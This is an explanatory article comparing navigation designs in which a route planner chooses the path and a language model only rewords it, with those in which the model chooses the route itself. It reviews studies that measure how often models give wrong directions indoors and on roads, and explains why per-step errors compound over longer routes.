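# Separating route planning from language generation in navigation systems that use language models

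## A route planner that decides and a language model that only rewords

Navigation software finds a route and describes it to the traveller. Traditionally, a route planner finds the route. This conventional program searches a map for the path between two points that minimizes a quantity such as travel time or distance. A handful of stock sentences used to be enough to describe the result. Developers now also use language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word fragment, because they produce more natural directions and can hold a conversation. Language models also make occasional, unpredictable errors, so developers have to decide how much of the job to give them. One option is to have the planner choose the entire route and use the model only to reword the directions.

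### One trip, three arrangements

For example, a visitor at the main entrance of a hospital might want to reach the X-ray department. On a floor plan divided into square cells, the route runs four cells east along the main corridor and then three cells south along a side corridor. A pharmacy fills the corner between the two corridors, so there is no shortcut.

A developer can give the whole task to the language model, which receives an image of the floor plan and the visitor's question and writes directions. Any mistake that does not come from the floor plan is then the model's. In *Vision-Based Localization and LLM-based Navigation for Indoor Environments* (2025), which tried this set-up, the model sometimes suggested routes through walls and other places where nobody can walk. *CapNav* (2026), a test of indoor route choice for models that take images as well as text, found that the most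 common type of failure was a path that joined two places with no direct connection, or that ignored the start or end in the question. The models also reported closed doors and clutter that did not exist. This is usually called hallucination, meaning output that the model's input or the world does not support.

Alternatively, the model can make a tool call, which is a request to another program. The model turns the visitor's words into a request, a routing service computes the path, and the model reports the result. The service will not send the visitor through the pharmacy if its map shows the wall. But the model can still make mistakes when it writes the request or reports the route. It can ask for radiotherapy when the visitor wanted X-ray, or leave out the turn into the side corridor. *ChatPlanner* (2026), which concerns public transport, documents both kinds of failure. Models sent malformed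 requests to Google Maps even when they were given the correct format, and they used place names that the routing tools did not recognise. When they had to read routes off transit websites, they named London Bridge as the place to change instead of Waterloo and left out whole legs of a journey.

Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* let language models query its maps. In the documentation, Google similarly warns developers that the model's final answer may differ from what the server returned, so they should verify it. The route tool mainly returns a distance and a travel time. A model that wrote turn-by-turn directions from those two numbers alone would be making up the turns.

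The remaining arrangement separates the two jobs. The visitor picks the start and the destination from a menu, and the planner computes the path before any language model runs. The planner's software then writes the path as a command list, a series of short structured steps such as "east 4 cells, south 3 cells". The model rewords this list, which means turning it into natural sentences without changing any step. It can still make rewording errors, which are differences in meaning between the command list and the sentences. For example, it may write "north" for "south", drop a step, or add a landmark that the list does not contain. Landmarks are a particular risk. In *Structured Maps for Landmark-Based Route Instructions with LLMs* (2026), models that chose landmarks for street directions sometimes misread the coordinates and put the landmark on the wrong side of the street.

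If the map shows open floor where the pharmacy stands, or still has X-ray in last year's location, the planner will compute a route that is optimal on the map but wrong in the building. The language model can also introduce an error when it rewords the steps, and a visitor who follows a mistaken "north" gets just as lost as one whose model made up the whole route. But when the map is accurate, the separation provides a correct list of steps outside the model, and a program or a person can compare the sentences with it.

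### How a planner finds the shortest path

A planner needs its map as a graph, a set of points, called nodes, and the links between them. In road data, the nodes are junctions and the links, or arcs, are the travelable stretches between them (Dale, Geldof and Prost, 2005, *Using Natural Language Generation in Automatic Route Description*). A route is a sequence of arcs. Each arc has a direction, so a one-way street has arcs in only one direction. Indoors, a developer can use an occupancy grid, a map divided into cells that are each free or blocked. Every free cell becomes a node with links to its free neighbours, and the pharmacy's cells are left out of the graph.

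Each link has a cost, such as its length. The cost of a path through nodes v₀, v₁, …, vₙ is the sum over its links:

C = c(v₀, v₁) + c(v₁, v₂) + … + c(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)

The shortest path is the one with the lowest total. In the hospital, the corridor route totals 4 + 3 = 7. Suppose a back passage past the café has a first stretch of 2 and a second of 7, for a total of 9. A program that always took the next stretch with the lowest value would head for the café. A shortest-path algorithm compares totals and returns the corridor route.

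Which route the planner chooses depends on what the graph's edge weights measure. Dale and colleagues point out that the fastest and the shortest road route are not necessarily the same, and that some planners let the user avoid toll bridges. The same program can plan routes for wheelchair users if a developer removes the stairs from the graph. If the developer misses a staircase, the program may return a route that includes it.

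### Why a language model's output varies

A language model instead builds its text one fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, given everything written so far. The software draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The finished text is therefore one of many that the same model could have produced from the same input. If the probabilities after "at the end of the corridor, turn" are 97% for "right", 2% for "left" and 1% for "around", about 20 of 1,000 visitors will read "left".

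A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidate. If the model's raw score for fragment i is zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which reduces the probability of "left" from 2% to about 0.04%. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely candidate approaches one, so the output should be the same every time.

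In practice, a model's output often varies even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines reported giving a large model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was processing. When the researchers replaced the routines with ones that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts matched. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also reports variation at temperature zero, with identical prompts giving distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model from Meta. At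 a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input. This doesn't tell us whether the output is correct. The Feynman texts first differed where 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and both are true. Answers that are consistently wrong are more worrying for navigation. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked several models each question of a multiple-choice knowledge test ten times, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the questions, but it was consistently wrong on 18% of all the questions. Small models, the kind that would run on a phone, were typically consistent on only 50%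 to 80%.

Like that larger Llama model, a planner with a missing wall in its map will send every visitor into the pharmacy. Determinism is still useful, because a tester who tries that trip once will find the fault, and it will stay fixed once repaired. A language model that wrongly says "left" 2% of the time has a better than one in three chance of passing fifty tests without making the error.

### Deciding what to say, then how to say it

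The separation predates today's language models by decades and comes from natural language generation, the field that builds programs to turn data into text. Classical systems worked in stages. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, note the parallel with psychologists' models of human speech, in which a speaker decides what to say and then how to say it. Reiter's *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (1996) described three tasks that almost all applied systems performed: choosing and organising the information, planning the sentences, and producing grammatical text. Sentence planning might merge "Sam has high blood pressure" and "Sam has low blood sugar" into one sentence, or replace a name with a pronoun. According to Reiter, these operations make the text more fluent without changing its information content.

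Dale and colleagues built Coral, a system for giving driving directions. It took each route from a commercial way-finding system and generated only the description, using rules and no language model. Putting each piece of information in its own sentence gave stilted directions: follow Liverpool Street for 86 metres, you are at George Street, turn right. Coral combined such pieces, for example into an instruction to follow Liverpool Street until reaching George Street. It also marked the end of the trip by St. Andrew's Cathedral instead of by a distance of "8 metres". An earlier version had given indoor directions around a university department.

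Dale and colleagues also saw that careful wording involves more than preserving the steps. "Turn left at the traffic lights" can accurately describe the right junction, but if an earlier junction also has traffic lights, the driver may turn too soon even though the planned route has not changed.

Two decades later, *Grid2Guide* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2025) used a small language model for the wording. The indoor system converts a floor plan into an occupancy grid, finds a path with the A* search algorithm and compresses that path into a list of commands, which the model then rewords. Haque and colleagues restrict the model to "purely textual transformation", and their prompt forbids it to add or reorder steps. They expect this design to lower the risk of chance navigation errors and to save time, because the model no longer has to process an image.

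Haque and colleagues know of no earlier work that combined classical path planning with a language model for indoor navigation. That may be so, but Coral already divided the work this way, and the new element is the component that does the wording. Programmers can inspect a rule that merges two sentences and check that it keeps the content, whereas a language model is instructed to keep the content and does so most of the time. Haque and colleagues do not address this difference when they argue that A* is deterministic and therefore found the same path on every trial, and "hence the exact same navigation instructions". They are right about the path, but identical instructions would also require a deterministic language model, and they list randomness among the model settings they tuned.

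### What the language model adds, and when templates are enough

Developers have good reasons to want a language model, including spoken use. Moore (2025), in *Google Maps navigation gets a powerful boost with Gemini*, announced that drivers could talk to Google's model without touching the phone. They could ask for a cheap restaurant with vegan options along the route, ask about parking there, and then tell it to navigate there. The same update replaced directions like "turn right in 500 feet" with "turn right after the Thai Siam Restaurant". Distances are a poor guide for many people, and Dale and colleagues cite several experiments in which travellers found them hard to estimate.

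A model can also adjust its tone for a child or an anxious patient and write in the visitor's language. Preferences differ even among people who share a language. When Dale and colleagues tested their directions with three driving teams, one navigator relied on distances and preferred the plain list of steps, while the other two found a version with summarised segments more useful. The trial was very small, but it suggests that no single wording will suit everyone.

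Answering follow-up questions may be the most attractive feature, but a model that only rewords is poorly suited to it. The command list for the X-ray trip does not mention toilets, so a model asked about them would have to go beyond rewording, either by guessing or by consulting another source.

For the directions alone, a developer may not need a language model. A template is a fixed sentence with blanks that a program fills in, such as "Walk [direction] for [number] cells." Templates give full control over output quality, according to *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017), but they take labour to write by hand and scale poorly where an application needs much linguistic variety. Indoor directions need little variety, because a start, a straight stretch, a change of floor and an arrival cover most trips. The Grid2Guide prompt already dictates the opening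 words for the first step, the middle steps, the escalator and the last step, so the model is more or less filling in templates, and it does so slowly. A query took about 17 seconds on average on a desktop computer, of which the path search took less than a hundredth of a second.

The traditional complaints about templates, which Reiter listed in *NLG vs. Templates* (1995), are real. A small change of style can mean rewriting a large collection, "N iterations were run" is ungrammatical when N is 1, and translating by swapping in a foreign set of strings gives mediocre text. But Reiter also thought that a small set of templates was unlikely to be a maintenance problem, and that a developer could often avoid the grammar problem by rephrasing ("Number of iterations run: 1"). *Real versus Template-Based Natural Language Generation* (van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune, 2005) disputed the received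 view that template systems must be inferior in maintainability, linguistic foundation or quality.

Directions suit templates better than most texts do. Five sentence types in ten languages make fifty templates, and translators can read all of them before anyone uses the system, which is impossible with every sentence a model might write. Van Miltenburg and Lin still regard rules and templates as the most reliable way to generate text without human help, because they do not hallucinate. They observe that rule-based text is correct but not always fluent, that the reverse is true of neural text, and that it is unclear how to guarantee both. A hospital that wants "east 4 cells, south 3 cells" read aloud in English and Spanish should use templates. A language model is worth the risk when the wording has to vary with the listener or the surroundings in more ways than anyone can write out beforehand.

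## How often language models give wrong directions when they choose the route

Language models that choose the route themselves have often given wrong directions, though they are improving. In 2024, researchers asked three models for directions on six real trips, and 17 of the 18 answers contained an error serious enough to mislead the traveller. Later systems got most of their instructions right, and at least one recent model can draw a correct path through a maze. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, models still often failed on longer routes through real buildings.

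Error rates from different studies are hard to compare because some researchers score each instruction and others score the whole trip. If a hospital visitor gets ten instructions and nine are right, the directions are 90% accurate by the first method, but the visitor may still end up in the wrong department.

### Driving and walking directions from memory

In early 2024, Volkswagen presented a car with ChatGPT in its voice assistant, and several other carmakers announced similar plans. *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models could plan a trip, comparing GPT-4, Gemini and Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model. All three are long out of date, so the results are now only of historical interest.

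The three driving trips started at a campus car park and led to a baseball stadium in Washington, a paintball centre in the suburbs and a state park in rural Virginia. Chen and colleagues compared the models' directions for these trips with routes from Waze, a navigation app. The other three trips were walks on and around the campus for people who cannot read road signs, so the models had to give directions by landmarks. The researchers walked these routes to check that the landmarks existed and looked as described.

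They counted an error as major if it could mislead travellers or take them to a different destination, with no easy way to recover. On the road, the major errors were:

- a gap between two roads that the model treated as joined
- a turn in the opposite direction, such as I-95 South for I-95 North
- a wrong or missed motorway exit

In walking directions, the major errors were a gap of three or more buildings, a route that missed its destination, and a landmark that did not exist or did not match its description. Errors in a small area counted as minor, because a traveller could probably recover by reading signs or asking someone. One example was a half-mile gap near the car park.

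The number of major errors in each answer was:

| Trip | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium (21 miles by Waze) | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Paintball centre (30 miles) | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| State park (291 miles) | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Short walk | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium walk | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Long walk | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Only Gemini's directions for the medium walk had no major error, and they had a minor one.

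The gaps in the directions were often large. On the way to the paintball centre, Gemini sent the driver from University Drive directly onto a highway, VA-28, although the two roads are 8.8 miles apart. Its directions covered 6 miles of road and left out another 28 miles. Mistral ended the same trip at an address that does not exist, on a road with a similar name in another town. A route planner can join University Drive to VA-28 only if its map contains a link between them.

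Gemini's route to the state park was 462 miles long, while Waze's was 291. Chen and colleagues say a person would see at a glance that such a route is absurd, and they suggest that models look up the approximate distance as a check. That would have exposed Gemini's route, but the length of GPT-4's route to the same park, 271 miles, looked reasonable even though the route had eight major errors and ended more than a mile from the park.

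An answer can give wrong directions and still get other details right. When GPT-4 was asked to get a fan to the stadium two hours before a game, it found the starting time of 4:05 p.m. and advised leaving by 1 p.m. Chen and colleagues scored the time limit separately from the route and accepted that the answer met it, but the directions had eight major errors. A traveller who confirmed the game time might trust the rest of the answer too.

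The walking directions were also needlessly complicated. Students usually make two turns on the short walk, while the models' routes had seven or eight. GPT-4's route passed a statue, a clock tower, a pond, a bridge, a theatre and the student union.

None of the models had a usable map. Gemini could link to Google Maps but could not get directions from it as text, so its written routes came from the model alone. No answer warned the user that it was written without a usable map, and the only caution was a general line in the interface about possible mistakes.

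The study covers six trips from one campus and reports only one route per model for each trip, which is too little data to give a reliable error rate for any of these models. Chen and colleagues note that no model was consistently the best and take this as a reason to try smaller, specialised models. The test is weak support for that conclusion, because Mistral had the fewest major errors on one drive and the most on the next. The size of the errors is more informative, since a driver can't work around directions that leave out 28 miles.

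### Directions from a floor plan

A model given a map does not need to have learned which roads or corridors connect. In *Towards a Method for LLM-enabled Indoor Navigation*, Coffrini, Zadenoori and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the official maps of Bergamo Airport, Bologna Airport and the Orio Center, a shopping mall. For each building, they asked for one short, one medium and one long route, plus two harder ones, such as the way to the nearest toilet.

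In early trials, the model treated places listed together in the legend as neighbours in the building, so the researchers removed the legends by hand. They also revised the instructions to the model several times to prevent systematic errors. They then compared each direction in the model's answers with the best route, and counted it as incorrect if it sent the visitor the wrong way or required something impossible, such as walking through a wall.

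Only 94 of the 186 indications were correct, or about 51%. The share was 59% for Bologna, 52% for the mall and 38% for Bergamo. The best answer, for the long route through the mall, had 14 correct indications out of 18, or 78%. Each of the 15 answers contained at least three incorrect indications.

Some of these errors concerned landmarks along an otherwise correct path. On the way to a café in the mall, the model correctly directed the visitor south and then straight ahead. But it put a shop called Clayton on the left instead of the right, and placed it before another shop that the visitor would reach first. Coffrini and colleagues classify about 16% of the incorrect indications as partially correct for reasons like these. Counting all of these as correct would raise the share of correct indications to just under 60%.

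Coffrini and colleagues argue that such mistakes do not harm the visitor's overall progress. But they also warn that a visitor who finds a shop on the wrong side may turn around and get lost, even if every later instruction is right. The warning is more convincing, because people use landmarks to check that they are still on the route, and a false landmark gives them reason to doubt correct directions.

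The left and right errors may have occurred because the model often described the building from the viewpoint of someone looking at the map. A shop on the left side of the map is on the right of a visitor walking towards the bottom of the map. The model also gave routes through walls where the map used similar colours for walls and floors.

A crowded map seemed to matter more than a complicated layout. Bergamo Airport has a single main corridor, but its map is full of small icons and closely spaced numbers, and the model did worst there. It did better on the mall, which has many more corridors and turns. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the comparison covers just three maps.

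#### Why the later result was better

The same group soon reported a much higher score in *LLM-Guided indoor navigation with multimodal map understanding* (Coffrini, Barsocchi and colleagues, 2025), with an average of 86.59% correct indications and a maximum of 97.14%. If that maximum is again for a single answer, even the best answer contained an error.

*Enterprise AI Analysis of LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding*, an undated summary by OwnYourAI.com, a company that sells custom AI systems, describes three experiments. Accuracy was about 50% in the original test. It rose to about 73% when the researchers redrew each map by hand as a simpler, graph-like picture, and then to almost 87% when they used a more powerful model and better prompts. OwnYourAI.com credits the last gain to the model, but the prompts changed at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show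 how much each contributed.

The larger improvement therefore came from people, who reduced the map from a picture to places and connections before the model saw it. Those are most of what a route planner needs. Even with this help, the model got more than one in eight directions wrong and, according to the same summary, took about five minutes to answer.

*Vision-Based Localization and LLM-based Navigation for Indoor Environments* tested ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, on a simple office floor plan. It gave correct instructions 75% of the time on average and took more than three minutes per query. Three of the four researchers also built Grid2Guide, in which a search algorithm chooses the route.

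### Success on whole trips

Scores for single instructions overstate the visitor's chances of arriving, because errors compound over a route. Tests that score whole trips show that success falls quickly as routes get longer. *Floorplan2Guide*, a system for blind and low-vision people, offers a direct comparison.

In *Floorplan2Guide* (2025), three models gave directions for 13 short, 13 medium and 13 long routes on the same floor plan. Each model worked once from the picture alone and once with a graph made from the picture. The numbers of successful routes were:

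| Model | Graph | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | no | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | no | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | yes | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Every model did worse as the routes got longer. Coffrini and colleagues saw no such pattern, but they scored each direction separately. A model can be equally accurate on each direction in long and short routes and still fail more often on long routes, because they have more directions to get wrong.

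The graph led to only one or two more correct routes in each of the nine comparisons. Claude with a graph still failed on 6 of the 13 long routes. Simplified maps apparently helped far more in tests by Coffrini's group, but the two studies used different buildings, models and scores, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

*LLM-Guided Agentic Floor Plan Parsing for Accessible Indoor Navigation* (2026), a later paper by the *Floorplan2Guide* researchers, describes a system of several cooperating AI agents. A sighted evaluator listened to the directions and walked 39 routes in a university building in Maryland. A route counted as successful only if the evaluator reached the right destination without leaving the instructed path or meeting a safety hazard. The best results were 12 of 13 short routes, 10 of 13 medium ones and 8 of 13 long ones.

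That is one more route than Claude with a graph managed at each length. With 13 routes per group, one route changes the score by almost eight percentage points, so the lead could easily be luck. The fall from 92% on short routes to 62% on long ones matches the pattern for all three earlier models and is easier to believe.

Some failures began before the model chose a route. The software sometimes misjudged the position of a text label on the floor plan, which caused errors in the graph and then in the directions. A conventional planner searching the same graph would have the same problem.

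The results may also overstate how well the directions would work for blind people, the intended users. A blind person told to "turn left at the end of the corridor" first has to find the end without seeing it, whereas a sighted person can see an open doorway and make sense of a vague instruction.

### Guidance for blind people from photographs

Blind people also need help with short distances, such as the way to an empty chair in a classroom. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can describe a photograph and suggest a path. In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well five such models did this. The models are old for a 2026 paper and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

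The researchers photographed 13 scenes in classrooms and offices, with backpacks, coats and boxes on the chairs or in the way. They put three questions to each model about each scene and repeated every question ten times, which gave 390 answers per model. Two graduate students who had no other part in the project judged whether each answer led to the right destination, gave the best route and warned about obstacles. The shares of correct answers were:

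| Model | Destination | Route | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 87% | 82% |
| Llava-mistral | 66% | 67% | 74% |
| Llava-qwen | 40% | 38% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 13% | 64% |

The best model scored 92% on routes and the worst scored 13%, although the products were about the same age. A developer would have learned very little about either model from a figure for language models in general.

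GPT-4o's 92% route accuracy also overstates how often its answers are fully correct, since the user needs the destination, the route and the warnings to be right in the same answer. GPT-4o failed on the destination in 19% of its answers, on the route in 8% and on obstacles in 16%. Li and colleagues do not report how many answers were correct on all three, but the share must lie between 57%, if the failures never occurred together, and 81%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

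The researchers also asked simpler questions 100 times per picture to test whether the models were consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always counted the chairs correctly in scenes with four and six, but always miscounted them in the scene with five. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, correctly identified the nearer of two chairs in 97% of attempts with one picture, but in only 61% with its mirror image. GPT-4o recognised that a seat with a laptop and a backpack was taken in 95% of attempts, but in only 7% after the researchers hung the backpack on the chair and moved the laptop.

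Asking the model again would not correct consistent errors like these, and a developer who tests only a few scenes may miss them. The photographs were also clear and still, and Li and colleagues caution that moving people, poor light and motion blur could change the results.

Blind users can't easily detect these mistakes themselves. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), six blind and low-vision participants rated descriptions of street scenes. The descriptions generally reduced their fear and gave them actions they could carry out. Participants wanted a short overview first, then details, and they preferred distances in metres or steps to general warnings such as "watch out for cars". They also preferred descriptions that a person had edited, though they didn't know which ones those were.

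These ratings show what makes directions useful, but participants who can't see the photograph can't check the directions against it. Kim and colleagues therefore had sighted people judge whether the directions and distances were correct, whether the text mentioned the hazards and whether it contained hallucinations. Errors also matter more because participants preferred exact distances. "Four steps forward" is more dangerous than "go ahead carefully" if the number is wrong, although it is more helpful if the number is right.

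### Robots that lose their place

A model can fail to follow even a correct route if it loses track of its position. Researchers study this with robots that use a camera to follow a written route through an unfamiliar building. A person chooses the route beforehand, and a vision-language model chooses each movement. Most of this work uses simulated copies of real buildings.

In *Verify then Steer* (November 2026), Hou, Qi and colleagues identify a failure they call progress hallucination. A robot leaves the route, and the model treats what the camera shows there as evidence that the robot has completed the next instructions. In one example, the phrase "tan couch" is ambiguous and the robot goes the wrong way. It then passes similar-looking rooms, which the model mistakes for the dining room in the instructions. The robot stops indoors, although the last instruction is to wait outside the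 house.

To measure this, Hou and colleagues looked at attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of its input when it produces the next action. They divided the route into K instructions and calculated the share of attention pⱼ that went to each instruction j. The robot's apparent progress is the average position of that attention, on a scale from 0 for the first instruction to 1 for the last:

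μ = Σⱼ pⱼ (j − 1) / (K − 1)

Suppose a route has five instructions, and the model gives 10% of its attention to the third, 30% to the fourth and 60% to the fifth. Their positions on the scale are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so μ is 0.05 + 0.225 + 0.6 = 0.875, which means the model is working on the end of the route.

Actual progress is 1 − d/d₀, where d₀ is the starting distance to the goal and d is the current distance. A robot that started 20 metres from the goal and is now 16 metres away has an actual progress of 0.2.

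The researchers compared how far the model's attention had moved through the instructions (μ) with the robot's actual progress, in 100 failed runs by a system called NaVIDA and in successful runs. When attention had almost reached the end of the instructions, with μ at 0.95 or above, actual progress averaged 0.797 in the successful runs but only 0.184 in the failed runs. The robot in the failed runs had therefore closed less than a fifth of the distance on average.

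To test the cause, Hou and colleagues then replaced recent off-route camera images with plain grey ones and had the model process the same moment again. In more than 91% of these trials, the model's attention moved back to earlier instructions. This is good evidence that the misleading images had shifted its attention to later instructions, although attention is an indirect measure of what drives a model's decisions.

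Failures were common. On a standard test of 1,839 trips in buildings new to the models, three leading systems stopped within three metres of the goal on 54%, 61% and 65% of trips. NaVIDA, the system that scored 61%, came that close at some point on almost 70% of trips, but on roughly 9% it carried on instead of stopping.

The paper's remedy is a separate detector that examines the model's internal state whenever the robot is about to stop. If the detector raises an alarm, the software deletes some of the older camera images and lets the robot continue. This raised success rates by three to seven percentage points, but the best system still failed on nearly a third of the trips.

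The model's own confidence would be a poor substitute for the detector. Hou and colleagues tested how well different signals separate failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 50% is chance. Two measures based on the model's output probabilities scored 51% and 52%, and the detector scored 85%. However, the detector caught fewer than half of the failures at the setting the researchers chose to limit false alarms.

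These robots had only a camera and a written route. A system that also stores the planned path and tracks the robot's position could compare the two directly. Hou and colleagues compared them this way to find where each run went wrong, marking the first of three consecutive steps more than one metre from the reference path. The comparison needs no language model, but it needs a reliable position, which can be hard to obtain indoors.

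### Newer models on mazes and floor plans

Some recent models can find a path in a picture. Domijan, a researcher at the University of Rijeka in Croatia, showed four models 20 drawn mazes, each five times, and asked them to draw a path between two points without crossing a wall. Ten of the mazes had no such path. ChatGPT-5.2 solved the mazes, but Grok, Gemini and the older ChatGPT-4o failed, crossing walls or replacing the maze with a new one.

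This is a clear advance on the models whose directions went through the walls of an Italian shopping mall. The mazes without a solution are an especially useful test, because a navigation system has to recognise when there is no way through. If a locked door closes the only corridor to X-ray, the system should tell the visitor that they can't get there that way.

*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models the layouts of furnished rooms as structured data and asked them to calculate distances, angles, free space and paths. The models did not have to interpret a picture, so they could not have made mistakes by misreading colours or crowded icons. They calculated distances and angles well in clean, artificial rooms, but much less accurately on real floor plans. They did badly at finding the shortest path that avoided every object.

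In one typical error, the models added up the areas of overlapping objects and so counted the shared part twice. A six-square-metre rug with a two-square-metre table on it covers six square metres of floor, not eight. The models had the numbers but calculated the total incorrectly.

The maze and floor plan results are compatible because the tasks differ. A maze has corridors with clear edges, and any unbroken path to the exit is a solution. In a furnished room, the model has to compare many possible paths and calculate whether each one clears the corners of the furniture.

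All the tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a hospital can't infer from a good result on mazes how often a model will send visitors to the wrong department. To find out, the hospital would have to test the model on its own floor plans and follow whole routes to the end, including long routes and routes with a closed door.

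## How far separation reduces route errors

The argument for letting a planner choose the route rests on three premises:

1. When a language model chooses the route, its errors compound, so it can get most steps right and still get most routes wrong.
2. A model that almost always picks a possible next turn may still fail when something disturbs the route.
3. A planner avoids both problems, and a model that only rewords the planner's steps adds fewer errors than the planner removes.

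There is good evidence that errors compound and that some models cope badly with disturbances, although researchers have since revised part of the explanation. Each developer has to measure whether rewording adds fewer errors than the planner removes.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a route right with probability p, and a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all n steps are right is then

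P = pⁿ

The later system by Coffrini and colleagues got a little over 86% of its instructions right. At that rate, and if errors are independent, a ten-step route would be entirely correct only about 22% of the time.

Small gains per step make a large difference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a faultless run falls to a chosen level s:

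H = ln s / ln p

With s set to 50%, the two formulas give:

| Each step right | Ten-step route wholly right | Steps until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 22% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets the model handle routes ten times as long, although the gain looks minor in a test of single steps.

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration. It assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays the same along the route and that nobody recovers from a mistake.

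The independence assumption matters most when accuracy is low. At 86% accuracy per step, ten-step routes contain 1.4 errors on average. If the errors all fell on the same routes, 14% of routes would be wrong at every step and the other 86% would be perfect. If every route contained at least one error, no route would be right. The 22% figure, which assumes independent errors, therefore lies in a possible range from 0% to 86%. The range is only 90% to 99% at 99% accuracy per step, and 99% to 99.9% at 99.9%, so independence hardly matters for an accurate model.

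Real errors do cluster. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 32-character code. The model had to call simple tools 196 times in a fixed order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. One wrong digit would make the code wrong. On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs produced no code because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers stopped a development run.

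By the formula, 62% success over 196 steps corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step. But seven of the long runs skipped exactly the same part of the procedure, rounds 40 to 47 out of 64, which would almost never happen if errors were independent. A navigation model with a similar fault might fail at one junction. Every visitor whose route crossed it would then get lost, with little effect on the average score.

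Accuracy does not always stay constant over a long task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of those that answered directly, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not fall below even until turn 69.

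The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation and found that the models made more new mistakes when it contained earlier ones. This also happened with larger models, but not with models trained to reason before answering. For a model that gives directions turn by turn without reasoning first, pⁿ may therefore be too high.

A 22% chance of wholly correct directions may understate a traveller's chance of arriving, since a visitor who walks into a dead end can turn back or read a sign. The best evidence on arrival comes from people who walk the routes, and their success rate also falls as routes get longer. *LLM-Guided Agentic Floor Plan Parsing for Accessible Indoor Navigation* also reports results for a larger and more complex floor plan, where the system succeeded on 10 of 13 short routes, 8 of 13 medium ones and 5 of 13 long ones. The decline is consistent with compounding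 errors, although long routes also tend to pass through more confusing places.

### Manhattan taxi routes with forced detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model can be nearly perfect at every step and still be unreliable as soon as a trip departs from the expected route. The study used models trained only on directions for Manhattan taxi rides.

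The researchers represented the streets as a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links. Each training example named an origin and a destination, then listed compass directions, such as north or northeast, followed by a marker for the end of the trip. The training data did not include the graph itself. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on "noisy" shortest paths, for which the researchers varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

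The first model found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations. For all three models, nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were possible at the given intersection. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the models had learned the street map.

The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. The destination always remained within reach. The share of valid routes was:

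| Chance of a forced turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, most routes contain no detours. A 32-turn route, for example, has a little more than a one in four chance of containing at least one. If the test routes were about that long, a single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-paths model fail.

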